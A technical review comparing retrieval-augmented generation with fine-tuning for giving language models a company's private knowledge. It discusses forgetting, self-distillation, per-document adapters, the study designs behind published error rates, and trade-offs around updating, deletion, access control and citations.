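The damage was greatest when all the training facts were new to the model. Early in training, such a model answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly, and after 50 passes through the training data it answered 25.8%. On questions the original model had reliably got right, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Stopping early avoids most of the harm, but the model has not yet learned most of the new facts, so this does not help a company that wants to teach it the handbook. Gekhman and colleagues also tried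 replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". This prevented the decline in accuracy but taught the model no new facts.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in newer open-weight models. The researchers trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on other facts it had known well peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B ended 11 to 12 points below copies trained only on known facts, and lost 18 to 19 points on facts they had known less reliably. The study shares an author with the first one, so it is not a fully independent replication. Its largest model has 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much accuracy the largest commercial models would lose.

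#### Interference between similar names

Lack of storage space is an unlikely explanation. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a later part of the series that began with the biographies, estimates that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore store about 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A staff handbook would take up a tiny fraction of that.

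Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented places and the countries they belong to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. After a million facts with realistic names, its accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points, but with codes it dropped by at most 4 points. Mixing random pieces into the realistic names gave intermediate losses. The model forgot more when its internal vectors for the invented names were more similar to those for real cities.

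Their explanation treats the model's store of facts as a matrix that turns a vector for the subject, the key **k**, into scores for possible answers. Training on one new fact changes the score of answer *y* for an old subject by

$$\Delta s_y(\text{old}) \;=\; \eta\,\big(\mathbf{u}_y\cdot(\mathbf{u}_a-\bar{\mathbf{u}})\big)\,\big(\mathbf{k}_{\text{new}}\cdot\mathbf{k}_{\text{old}}\big)$$

where η is the learning rate, **u**_y the vector for answer *y*, **u**_a the vector for the new fact's answer, and **ū** the average over the answers the model currently predicts. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the model represents both as cities. A code has little overlap with Milan, so the same lesson barely touches it. This simplified account predicts which facts suffer most, not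 how many the model will lose.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports the related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A company's employees, depots and products mostly have ordinary names, so facts about them are more like Bergadena than like the codes.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

The remedy that Kaplan and colleagues propose is self-distillation. They first train the model for one pass on facts it already knows, so that it learns the question format, and keep a frozen copy. They then train on the known and unknown facts together and penalise the model when its predictions move away from the copy's:

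$$\mathcal{L} \;=\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{copy}}\,\|\,p_{\theta}\big)$$

The first term is the next-token loss. The second, weighted by λ, is the same kind of penalty as in binary retrieval-augmented reward. The formula omits a scaling setting called temperature. Self-distillation needs no generated text, but the copy must also process every training example.

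| Training method, Qwen2.5-1.5B | New facts learned | Known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Self-distillation kept nearly all of the old knowledge and scored about one point lower on the new facts. LoRA alone protected the old knowledge only slightly. Training only the attention layers, the parts of the model that combine information from different positions in the text, protected old facts best because the model learned hardly any new ones. That suits a company that wants to teach the model a format and keep the facts in documents.

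Self-distillation also helped on ordinary instruction data, which introduces new facts by accident. On 15,000 such examples, accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points with self-distillation.

The 93.4%, however, is accuracy on the trained questions in their trained wording. GPT-4o also answered every news question correctly in its trained wording, but it failed almost half of the reworded ones. Kaplan and colleagues' main tests do not show whether self-distillation leaves new facts usable in other wordings. Lin and colleagues' method addresses the wording, but at full scale the model lost some skill in mathematics and programming. The two methods could be combined, since Lin and colleagues' changes the training text and self-distillation changes the loss.

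### Repeated updates, and a LoRA for each document

A company's documents change, so one successful training run is not enough. In *CRMA*, Nayudu, Nutakki and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on five subjects in turn, including law, medicine and finance. By the end, the model's loss on the earlier subjects had risen by about 43%. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so this does not mean that it got 43% more questions wrong.

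Training a separate LoRA for each subject on a frozen model kept the change within measurement noise, since a new adapter can't overwrite an old one. Nayudu and colleagues add a shared component that keeps learning across subjects, which lowered the loss by another 2%. They work for ModelBrew AI, the firm behind the method, and withhold some of the details needed to reproduce it. With their method, Gemma-2-9B still lost 6.5 points on a general knowledge test and 10.2 on school mathematics.

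This approach can be extended to give every document its own LoRA. Training each one separately would be slow, so document-to-LoRA methods train a second network, a hypernetwork, on many documents in advance. The hypernetwork then takes a new document as input and outputs the small LoRA matrices, with no generated restatements or separate training run. When the handbook changes, the company would run the new edition through the hypernetwork and discard the old adapter.

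A LoRA of the size described earlier, applied to one matrix in each of 32 layers, has about 2.1 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold roughly 520 kilobytes, about the size of a long handbook. The 2-bit figure is only a rough guide because it comes from whole models trained from scratch, and the hypernetwork might use the capacity inefficiently. An accuracy figure for such an adapter means little unless the test questions reword the document and ask about its facts in the reverse direction.

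If each document has its own adapter, the system also has to pick the right adapter for each question. The shop assistant who asks about headphones doesn't say which document covers refunds, so a program must search for it and may not find it.

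## Which makes fewer errors on the same questions, retrieval or fine-tuning?

Several research groups have tested a model with retrieval and a model fine-tuned on the same material on the same questions. Most report accuracy, but the figures below are error rates, the share of questions a system did not answer correctly. Some come from averaging or rearranging the published numbers.

### Continued pretraining on Wikipedia

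Most later comparisons start from *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft study of Mistral, Llama 2 and Orca 2, three open models with 7 billion parameters each. The researchers collected Wikipedia articles on the subjects of the test. They either continued each model's pretraining on that text or left the model unchanged and supplied up to five passages found by embedding search.

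Ovadia and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice exam questions in anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory, subjects already covered in the models' pretraining. Averaged over models, subjects and two styles of prompt, the error rate was 46.0% with neither method, 44.6% after fine-tuning by continued pretraining and 39.9% with retrieval. Retrieval was better than fine-tuning alone in 28 of the 30 comparisons, and the two exceptions, both with Llama 2, were differences of one or two percentage points.

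These figures somewhat overstate retrieval's lead. For each model and subject, the reported result is the best of five runs with one to five passages, picked by its score on the test questions. The team chose the fine-tuning settings on separate, paraphrased text. In anatomy, Mistral's error rate was 31.9% with two passages and 38.5% with one. Both are lower than the fine-tuned model's 43.0%, so the selection doesn't account for the whole gap.

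The other test covered facts the models could not have seen. GPT-4 wrote 910 four-option questions from Wikipedia text about events in the United States between August and November 2023, and people checked the questions. The table gives the error rates.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 51.9% | 64.7% | 54.4% |
| Continued pretraining | 49.6% | 78.1% | 48.9% |
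| Continued pretraining with ten paraphrases of each chunk | 41.2% | 60.8% | 43.4% |
| Retrieval | 12.5% | 41.5% | 12.4% |
| Retrieval plus continued pretraining with paraphrases | 17.0% | 48.0% | 17.4% |

After plain continued pretraining, Llama 2 did worse than random guessing, which would give a 75% error rate. Paraphrases lowered the error rate of all three models, and each additional one lowered it further, as one would expect from the experiments with invented biographies. But the best fine-tuned model still made more than three times as many errors as the same model with retrieval.

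The test suits retrieval unusually well, because each question comes from a single chunk that is also in the search index. It also compares retrieval with one of the weakest ways of training facts into a model. Ten paraphrases are very few compared with the hundreds of thousands of words per article that Lin and colleagues generated for Active Reading.

### A fine-tuned model that beat retrieval

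Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, added supervised fine-tuning to the comparison and found that it made fewer errors than retrieval. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama2-7B and an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 on more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events of 2024. Llama2-7B's error rate was 72.2% with no further training, 67.1% after continued pretraining, 32.8% with retrieval and 16.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The order was the same for the other two models.

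The 16.8% doesn't prove that training on questions and answers beats retrieval, because the two systems did different jobs. The supervised model was a classifier. The team replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that scores each of the four options, and trained the model to score the right option highest. It can't answer a question that comes without options. The retrieval system used the ordinary model, with no training on the task. The team gave it four chunks and three worked examples, and took whichever of the letters A to D it assigned the highest probability.

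The test questions also closely resembled the training questions. The team cut the event descriptions into 200-token chunks and had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each write two questions from every chunk. It trained the classifier on DeepSeek-R1's questions and tested it on GPT-4's. A chunk that short holds only a few facts, so the two models must often have asked about the same ones, with the same right answer.

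Some of the gain may come from clues in the questions rather than from learning the facts. Language models that write multiple-choice questions can, for example, make the right option longer or more specific than the wrong ones, and a classifier trained on thousands of such questions can learn these clues. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that supervised fine-tuning can mix learning facts with learning patterns in the task.

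The study's result on QASC, a set of science questions with eight options each, makes this more plausible. The classifier trained only on other QASC questions, not on the 17 million science sentences that the retrieval system searched. Llama2-7B's error rate still fell from 64% to 19%, averaged over seven subjects, while retrieval brought it to 37%. Stored facts are unlikely to explain a gain that large unless many test questions reuse facts from the training questions.

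The team also applied LoRA only to the attention layers when fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues found that a small model trained only in those layers learned about 1% of the new facts. If the same holds here, the classifier would have had trouble storing the events of 2024, and its 16.8% must be due in large part to something else. The continued-pretraining figure would then be too pessimistic, since that model was trained the same way. The paper also describes training chunks of 1,000 tokens, each sharing 200 with its neighbour, and a limit of 300 tokens per training sequence. If both settings applied, the continued-pretraining model was trained on less than two fifths of the text.

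To check whether the classifier learned facts or the question writers' habits, the team could train it on questions about half of the events and test it on the other half, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with invented people. Its result on the unseen events would return towards 75% if it had learned facts, but not if it had learned habits. The comparison would also be fairer if the retrieval system's reader were trained on DeepSeek's questions too, with passages in the prompt. With retrieval, the instruction-tuned Llama 2 made 24.7% errors and the plain version made 32.8%, so general instruction tuning alone cut errors by about eight percentage points.

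### Training on synthetic text

EntiGraph is a more serious attempt to store documents in the weights. A language model lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then writes new text about how they relate. The researchers continue pretraining another model on that text. Like Active Reading, EntiGraph restates the same facts in many settings.

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B, without access to the texts, on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long articles and stories. The original model got 60.5% wrong, and after training on 455 million tokens of synthetic text generated by EntiGraph, it got 43.8% wrong. Training on the articles themselves made the model worse than the original, and training on simple rephrasings of them helped much less than EntiGraph. Each doubling of the synthetic text brought roughly the same improvement, though the researchers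 expect this to level off eventually.

*Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford dissertation (Zitong Yang, 2026), covers the same work and includes open-book experiments. In those experiments, retrieval lowered the original model's error rate by 20.9 points, to 39.6%. The trained model with retrieval had an error rate of 37.4%. Zitong Yang is not the Yang of the 2024-events study.

EntiGraph gained 16.7 points with no documents in the prompt, about four fifths of the 20.9 points gained with retrieval. The gap is much smaller than in the Microsoft study, and the main difference between the two studies is the training text. The questions also differ. QuALITY asks readers to interpret a long text, and an 8-billion-parameter model gets many such questions wrong even with the relevant passages in its prompt, which limits the advantage of retrieval.

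### Free-form answers

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but few users ask them. Three studies with free-form answers come from agriculture, a university admissions office and a car maker.

In *RAG vs Fine-tuning*, Balaguer, Benara and colleagues (2024) extracted text from agricultural PDFs, generated questions and answers from it, fine-tuned several models on them and had GPT-4 judge the results. They report that fine-tuning raised accuracy by over 6 percentage points and that retrieval added 5 more. According to *Retrieval-Augmented generation (RAG) vs LLM fine-tuning*, a blog post by the software vendor Kore.ai, these gains took GPT-4's accuracy from 75% to 81% and then to 86%, which means its error rate fell from 25% to 19% and then to 14%.

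The drops of 6 points from fine-tuning and then 5 from retrieval don't show that fine-tuning removes more errors, because the method added second has fewer errors left to remove. Suppose that fine-tuning alone removes 6 points, retrieval alone removes 9, and both together remove 11. If fine-tuning is added first, it removes 6 points and retrieval removes 5, so fine-tuning looks stronger. If retrieval is added first, it removes 9 points and fine-tuning removes 2, so retrieval looks stronger.

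GPT-4 also answered three quarters of the questions correctly without any help, so the questions mostly tested public knowledge. In one experiment, the fine-tuned model drew on information from several regions to answer questions about a particular place, and the similarity between its answers and the reference answers rose from 47% to 72%. A search limited to a few passages might not produce this gain, though an answer can be similar to the reference without being correct. Balaguer and colleagues worked at Microsoft, which sells both retrieval and fine-tuning services and has no obvious stake in which performs better.

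*Enhancing Admission Inquiry Responses with Fine-Tuned Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Virabyan, 2026) used 210 real inquiries to the admissions office of the Higher School of Economics in Russia as test questions. The fine-tuned model was Google's Gemma 9B, trained with LoRA on about 8,000 question-and-answer pairs that DeepSeek R1 had written from the admissions documents. Two staff members assessed the answers on two measures, one for factual statements in general and one for precise data such as dates and web addresses.

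| | Errors on facts | Errors on precise data | Staff satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 77.7% | 74.4% | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 27.3% | 51.7% | 7.9 |
| Retrieval | 24.9% | 8.6% | 7.5 |
| Both | 7.3% | 11.7% | 8.9 |

On general facts, fine-tuning came within three points of retrieval. On dates and addresses, fine-tuning was wrong about half the time, while retrieval was wrong less than a tenth of the time. A general idea of the rules is little help to an applicant who has the wrong deadline, yet the staff rated the fine-tuned model slightly higher than the retrieval system. They may have valued its tone, which it had learned from the office's material. It is unclear whether the unaided and retrieval versions used the same Gemma model, because the paper calls the unaided one a "Baseline GPT Model".

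*Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful of the three studies. The team works mainly at BMW, which sells neither method. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 3B on questions about car manuals. They also tested the two GPT models on questions about internal vehicle-defect tickets, which are full of part numbers, error codes and abbreviations. GPT-4o wrote questions from every manual section and every ticket. The team used most of these questions for fine-tuning and kept 1,417 on manuals and 2,294 on tickets for the test. Each model answered with neither method, with fine-tuning, with retrieval and with both, and GPT-4o judged whether the free-form answers were correct.

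Retrieval beat fine-tuning in every comparison. Fine-tuning did not detectably improve GPT-4o on the manuals, but it raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama to about the level of GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

The paper's main measure is cost, and the error rates on the tickets can be worked out from it. Sturm and colleagues assume that a person spends $0.10 checking each answer. If the answer is wrong, the person either asks again, with probability *R*, or finds the answer by hand for $1. With an error rate *E* and a negligible price for running the model, the expected cost of a correct answer is

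$$C=\frac{0.10+(1-R)\,E}{1-R\,E}$$

If *C* is $1, *E* is 0.9 whatever the value of *R*, so a system that costs more than doing the work by hand must be wrong more than 90% of the time. On the tickets, the untrained model cost $1.43, which means an error rate of at least 93%. The fine-tuned model cost about as much, so its error rate was probably also above 90%. Training on more than 10,000 questions about the tickets had barely helped the model answer new ones.

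Part of the reason is that the training questions left out some of the tickets' content. The tickets average 393 tokens, and each had about three training questions. If none of them mentioned a certain part number, the fine-tuned model was never trained on it, while the search could return the whole ticket. The team correctly describes this as a realistic limit of training on questions and answers, but it means the fine-tuned model had less information than the retrieval system. Training on restatements of the full tickets might have done better.

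### A pilot on personal notes

Nayudu and colleagues also ran a small comparison of fine-tuning and retrieval on three public collections of personal notes. They fine-tuned TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 100 question-and-answer pairs from each collection. Their retrieval system gave the top three passages to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini also judged which system's answer was better, without being told which system had written each one.

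Retrieval won 58% of the 45 fact-lookup questions, 59% of the 45 that required combining several notes, and 67% of the 30 that asked for the author's style. The fine-tuned model won 25 of the 30 questions that required inference, such as what the author tends to value. The team concludes that the two methods suit different tasks.

The evidence for the lookup half of this is thin. Chance alone would produce at least 26 wins in 45 questions about one time in five. Over all 150 questions, retrieval won 52%. Only the inference result is clearly more than chance, and it is strange. The fine-tuned model's training loss ended at about 5, meaning it gave the correct next token a probability of around 0.6% on average. It had learned very little. The team also split the notes by file, so the test questions presumably came from files the model had not trained on. It is hard to see how such a model could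 know an author's values better than a much larger model reading the author's notes.

This may be because Gemini, told to answer from three passages, often replied that they didn't contain the answer, and the judge preferred any confident answer to that. The paper gives no breakdown that would confirm this. A win rate also doesn't measure how often either answer was right, since the better of two wrong answers still wins.

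The authors disclose that their employer, ModelBrew AI, has applied for a patent on its fine-tuning method, which gave them an interest in showing that retrieval does not always win. They decided in advance that retrieval would count as dominant only if it won at least 60% of the questions in every collection. It won 59%, 40% and 56%. They describe the pilot as good enough for an internal decision but not for publication as a finding, which seems right. The choice of reader models worked against their own method, since Gemini is far more capable than TinyLlama.

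### Using both at once

Results are mixed on whether a system that both retrieves facts and learns them through fine-tuning makes fewer errors than either method alone.

Ovadia and colleagues found that continued pretraining made the retrieval system worse on recent events for all three models. With Mistral, the error rate rose from 12.5% to 17.0%. On the exam subjects, combining continued pretraining with retrieval did about as well as retrieval alone (40.7% against 39.9%). EntiGraph training improved the retrieval system by 2.2 points. At BMW, adding fine-tuning to retrieval made no detectable difference for GPT-4o on the tickets or for Llama 3.3 70B on the manuals. Only the admissions system improved much, with errors on facts falling from 24.9% to 7.3%. Its errors on precise data rose from 8.6% to 11.7%, but with 210 inquiries that could be chance.

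How much the combination can add depends on whether the two methods fail on the same questions. Suppose the combined system is right whenever either method alone would be, and the failures are independent. Then its error rate is the product of the two:

$$E_{\text{both}} = E_{\text{fine-tuned}}\times E_{\text{retrieval}}$$

For the admissions facts, the product is 0.273 × 0.249, or 6.8%, close to the measured 7.3%. Fine-tuning and retrieval seem to have corrected each other's errors there. For EntiGraph, the product is 17%, less than half of the measured 37.4%. The model with retrieval also missed most of the questions that the trained model missed, probably because they were hard to interpret and neither method makes an 8-billion-parameter model better at interpreting questions. For Mistral on recent events, the product is 5%, against a measured 17.0%, and the combination was worse than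 retrieval alone. Training on raw text must have made the model worse at reading, and Ovadia and colleagues suggest forgetting as a cause.

The admissions model was trained on questions and answers of the kind the office receives, while the Microsoft models were trained on encyclopedia text. This difference fits the idea that fine-tuning helps a retrieval system when it teaches the reader model the task. But BMW also trained on questions and answers and saw no such gain in the two cases above.

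### What a fair test needs

The disagreements between these studies come largely from their designs, and each one points to something a fair comparison has to control.

A comparison of retrieval and fine-tuning should use the same language model for both, with the same amount of practice on test-like questions. If the fine-tuned model is TinyLlama and the model given retrieved passages is Gemini, the result reflects the gap between the two models. In the study of 2024 events, one side trained on thousands of test-like questions and the other got three, so the result reflects the difference in practice. The test should have four arms: the model alone, the fine-tuned model, the model with retrieval, and the model with retrieval after fine-tuning on prompts that included passages.

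The answers should be free-form. With *C* options, a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest has an error rate of

$$E=(1-k)\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)$$

With four options, a model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer is right about a quarter of the time. An error rate of 67.1% therefore means that the model did not know 89% of the answers, and 32.8% means that it did not know 44%. Guessing also shrinks the gap between methods, and the options give a trained model clues to exploit. A shop assistant who asks an open question about headphones gives the model no options to guess from and no such clues.

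The test questions should be new, but about facts that both methods had access to. Someone who didn't write the training questions should write them, preferably based on questions users ask. Some should ask for a fact in the reverse of the direction in which the training text states it, because fine-tuned models fail at that. The test should also include questions about documents that were in neither the training text nor the search index. If fine-tuning helps as much on those as on the rest, it has taught the model how to answer that style of question, not the facts.

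Those questions without an answer in the documents also let testers count refusals separately from wrong answers, which matters because either method can change how often a model declines. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an AI system for research groups, compared models with and without a simple search that returned five abstracts. Accuracy with the search was 21 points lower for Qwen3.6 and 18 points lower for Qwen3.8. Much of this came from refusals. Qwen3.6 declined 75% of the questions with retrieval and 23% without, because it refused when the abstracts lacked the answer instead of answering from memory. That is the right behaviour for questions about a company's private rules, but a test that counts only correct answers would record it as a failure of retrieval.

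Fine-tuning can have the same effect. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. One with 7 billion parameters correctly declined 90% of the unanswerable questions, up from 57% before the training. But it attempted only 43% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy on them fell from 58% to 25%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose one system gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong, and another gets 45 right, 5 wrong and declines 50. If declining counts as an error, the first has the lower error rate, at 40% against 55%. But if a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and declining scores zero, the first scores −60 and the second 30. Under this scoring, answering raises the expected score only when a system is more than 75% confident.

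Finally, the models should be large and current, because a gain on a 7-billion-parameter model may vanish on a stronger one. Ovadia and colleagues point out that GPT-4 already had nearly perfect scores on some of the exam subjects in their benchmark, which leaves little room for either method to improve. Results from instruction-tuned models also need not hold for reasoning models. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, found that ordinary document retrieval gave instruction-tuned models modest gains on difficult reasoning questions, but gave the corresponding reasoning models little or no gain and sometimes made them worse. Their questions did not depend on private facts, so the finding is weak evidence about questions that do, such as those about a staff handbook.

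None of the studies meets all of these conditions. BMW's comes closest, with the same readers in every arm, free-form answers and new questions. However, it did not count refusals separately, its models date from 2024, and the model that wrote the questions also judged the answers and was one of those tested. The admissions study used real applicants' questions, but only 210 of them, and its readers may have differed between arms. EntiGraph used one reader and questions that were not part of the training, but the questions were multiple choice and the model was small. The comparison of 2024 events does not meet the conditions on reader, format or model size, so its 16.8% should not be taken as evidence that storing facts in the weights works better.

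The best result for fine-tuning is still Lin and colleagues' Active Reading, where the fine-tuned model did as well as the same model given the right Wikipedia article. A real search would probably have done no better, since at best it would have found that article. But this test, too, used a small model, and it covered only simple facts.

The table lists the error rates. It omits the pilot on personal notes, which reported only win rates. A dash means the sources named above give no figure for that setting.

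| Study and questions | Format | Model | No help | Fine-tuned | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues, five exam subjects | Multiple choice | Average of three 7B models | 46.0% | 44.6% | 39.9% | 40.7% |
| Ovadia and colleagues, events of 2023, with paraphrases | Multiple choice | Mistral 7B | 51.9% | 41.2% | 12.5% | 17.0% |
| Yang and colleagues, events of 2024, continued pretraining | Multiple choice | Llama2-7B | 72.2% | 67.1% | 32.8% | – |
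| Yang and colleagues, events of 2024, supervised classifier | Multiple choice | Llama2-7B | 72.2% | 16.8% | 32.8% | – |
| EntiGraph, long articles | Multiple choice | Llama 3 8B | 60.5% | 43.8% | 39.6% | 37.4% |
| Lin and colleagues, Wikipedia facts | Free-form | Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 33.7% | About the same, with the right article supplied | – |
| Balaguer and colleagues, agriculture | Free-form | GPT-4 | 25% | 19% | – | 14% |
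| Virabyan, admissions, facts | Free-form | Gemma 9B | 77.7% | 27.3% | 24.9% | 7.3% |
| Virabyan, admissions, dates and addresses | Free-form | Gemma 9B | 74.4% | 51.7% | 8.6% | 11.7% |
| Sturm and colleagues, vehicle defect tickets | Free-form | GPT-4o | At least 93% | Probably over 90% | Lower | No detectable change from retrieval |

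## Is retrieval still needed where fine-tuning is possible?

Retrieval made fewer errors than fine-tuning in most of the comparisons, but Active Reading suggests that better training could close much of the gap. If it does, the case for retrieval will depend on things that a test on fixed questions doesn't measure. The case consists of seven separate claims:

- **Change.** When a document changes, updating an index is quicker and more reliable than updating weights.
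- **Deletion.** An operator can remove a document from an index completely, but not from weights.
- **Access.** A program can search only the files a user may open, while one set of weights serves every user alike.
- **Sources.** A user can check a retrieved passage.
- **Capacity.** A model's size limits how many facts it can hold, but not how many it can look up.
- **Replacement.** An index outlives the model that reads it.
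- **Cost.** Retrieval is cheaper.

### Missing knowledge and wrong behaviour

All seven claims are about facts, but some wrong answers aren't caused by missing facts. OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy*, a guide for developers, explains the difference with an exam analogy. A student can do well with an open textbook or after months of practice. A model that has never seen the retailer's refund rule needs retrieval, which is like the open textbook. A model that has the rule in its prompt but answers in the wrong tone or format needs fine-tuning, which is like the practice.

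The guide's main example, correcting mistakes in Icelandic sentences, is a task of the second kind. Answers are scored with BLEU, which measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how closely the wording matches a reference answer.

| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, instruction only | 62 |
| GPT-4, three examples in the prompt | 70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | 78 |
| GPT-4, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | 87 |
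| The same fine-tuned GPT-4, with retrieved examples added | 83 |

Adding retrieval lowered the score by four points. OpenAI concludes that the model had already learned the task and that the extra text was noise. But its guide advises developers who use retrieval to include retrieved material in the fine-tuning examples, and it doesn't mention doing so here. The drop may instead have come from giving the model a kind of prompt it wasn't trained on. In either case, the index held more corrected sentences, not facts the model lacked. The example therefore shows that retrieval is the wrong remedy for a behaviour problem, but not that fine-tuning can supply missing facts.

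### Change: following one amended rule

Suppose the retailer extends the limit for opened electronics from 14 days to 21. The customer who brought back her headphones after exactly three weeks should now get a refund. With retrieval, the change reaches the shop assistant like this:

1. An editor changes the sentence in section 7.2 and saves the file.
2. A program cuts that section into chunks again, computes new vectors, replaces the old chunks and discards any stored answers that relied on them.
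3. The next question about opened goods brings up the new chunk.
4. The reader finds "21 days" in its prompt and answers yes.

With fine-tuning, the editor makes the same change, but the rest is different:

1. Someone, or a language model, writes training examples that state the new limit in many ways.
2. A developer trains the model, either from the original weights on the whole handbook or from the current weights, which still hold the old limit.
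3. The developer tests whether the model gives the new limit when the question is reworded, applies it to particular cases, and still gets the other rules right.
4. If it passes, the developer swaps it in for the running model. If not, the work starts again.

The test in the third step is the hard one. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models could often repeat a changed medical guideline without applying it correctly to a patient. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found the same kind of gap in models trained on one statement repeated many times, which did worse at applying a fact or combining it with others than models trained on varied examples. Training on 24 different recall and paraphrase prompts helped the models use a fact, even though none of the prompts showed it in use. A company that does the first step well can therefore expect better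 results than Wu and colleagues got.

Retrieval can also fail at its last step, because the model may not follow the retrieved passage. In *TokenMem*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five open models passages that contradicted common knowledge in school science and medicine. The models followed the passage only 19% to 61% of the time. However, the team had compressed each passage to 64 tokens, which may have removed some of the evidence. A refund limit is also easier to accept than a false statement about medicine, because a general model has no strong expectation about this retailer's rule.

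If the retailer fine-tunes a model on last year's handbook and later adds retrieval to keep up with changes, the old limit in the weights conflicts with the new one in the retrieved passage, which is the kind of conflict Yu and colleagues measured. They reduced the problem by feeding the passage to the model through a separate trained channel, which raised Qwen3-4B's rate of following the passage from 20% to 69% on the science questions. But the same model's accuracy on ordinary news questions fell from 95.4% to 85.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B followed the medical passages less often than before.

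The claim about change therefore depends on the limits of present methods. It would fail if a method could turn an edited file into a reliable weight update within minutes without making the model less accurate on other facts, which is what document-to-LoRA hypernetworks aim to do. The claim also matters little to a company whose documents change once a year, since a few days of training and testing is then a small delay.

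### Deletion and access

Suppose a former employee asks the retailer to erase a disciplinary report. An operator deletes the file, its chunks, and any stored answers and logs that quote it. The program can then no longer put the report in a prompt, and the operator can confirm this by searching the index.

A model trained on the report still holds whatever it learned from it. Feldman and colleagues note that removing a fact from weights typically takes more training or a specialised objective, and often reduces general ability somewhat. Testing can't prove that the fact is gone, because an untried question may still bring it out. The only sure method is to return to the weights saved before training on the report and retrain on everything else.

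The best reply is to train a separate LoRA for each document on a frozen model, so that the operator can delete one adapter without changing the others. Deletion is then as clean as with an index, provided that neither the base model nor another adapter was trained on the same text. The claim therefore holds by construction for shared weights but not for separate adapters.

Feldman and colleagues went further and kept facts out of the weights from the start, storing them in an index that links each fact to its source document. Deleting a fact's entry removes it. But the method can't convert an existing model, because the model has to be pretrained on text with the facts marked. A smaller model does the marking, and any fact it misses goes through ordinary training and may end up in the weights.

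Retrieval also makes access easier to control. A model trained on a salary file can reveal salaries to anyone who can query it. Developers can train it to refuse, but its weights don't reliably identify the user. With retrieval, the program can filter documents by the user's permissions before the model receives any text.

Separate adapters help here as well, and they work neatly when each user's documents belong only to that user. A lawyer's own notes could go into an adapter that the program loads for nobody else. Shared files are harder. A company with ten permission groups has 1,023 possible combinations of membership. It could train an adapter for every combination in use, or ten adapters that the program adds together as needed:

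$$W' = W + \sum_{g\,\in\,G(u)} B_g A_g$$

Here *G*(*u*) is the set of groups that user *u* belongs to. The arithmetic is simple, but the developer trained each adapter separately, so they may interfere when combined. If someone moves a file from one group to another, the developer has to retrain both adapters, whereas the index needs only a new label on the file's chunks. The claim would be wrong if adapters could be combined reliably at the scale of a company's real permission groups.

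### Sources

Retrieval lets the user read the passage behind an answer, and a program can check that a quotation appears in the document, as Bloomberg's system does. An answer from the model's weights has no source passage to check, and any reference the model adds may be invented.

A program could search for support after a fine-tuned model has answered, and reject unsupported answers. This works in principle, but the company would then have to run the search system it hoped to avoid. A more serious objection to relying on sources is that many users never check them. A cited answer can also be wrong, since the source may be out of date. Sources are therefore most useful where a mistake would be serious and someone has time to check them.

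This claim is true by definition, because checking a source requires a source outside the model. A dependable method for tracing an answer in the weights back to the training documents that produced it could weaken the claim.

### Capacity: the in-tool learning theorem

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, compare a model that memorises facts with one that learns to look them up in a database. Each fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". If a model with *P* parameters of *b* bits each is to learn any possible set of such facts without a database, then

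$$P \;\geq\; \frac{|\mathcal{N}|}{b}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\log_2|\mathcal{V}_a|$$

where |𝒩| is the number of names, 𝒜 the set of attributes and |𝒱ₐ| the number of values that attribute *a* can take.

A model with *P* parameters of *b* bits has at most 2^(bP) different settings. The number of possible records for one person is the product of the |𝒱ₐ|, and the number of possible datasets for all the people is that product raised to the power |𝒩|. A model with a given setting always gives the same answers, so each possible dataset needs a different setting. Taking logarithms gives the inequality, which completes the proof.

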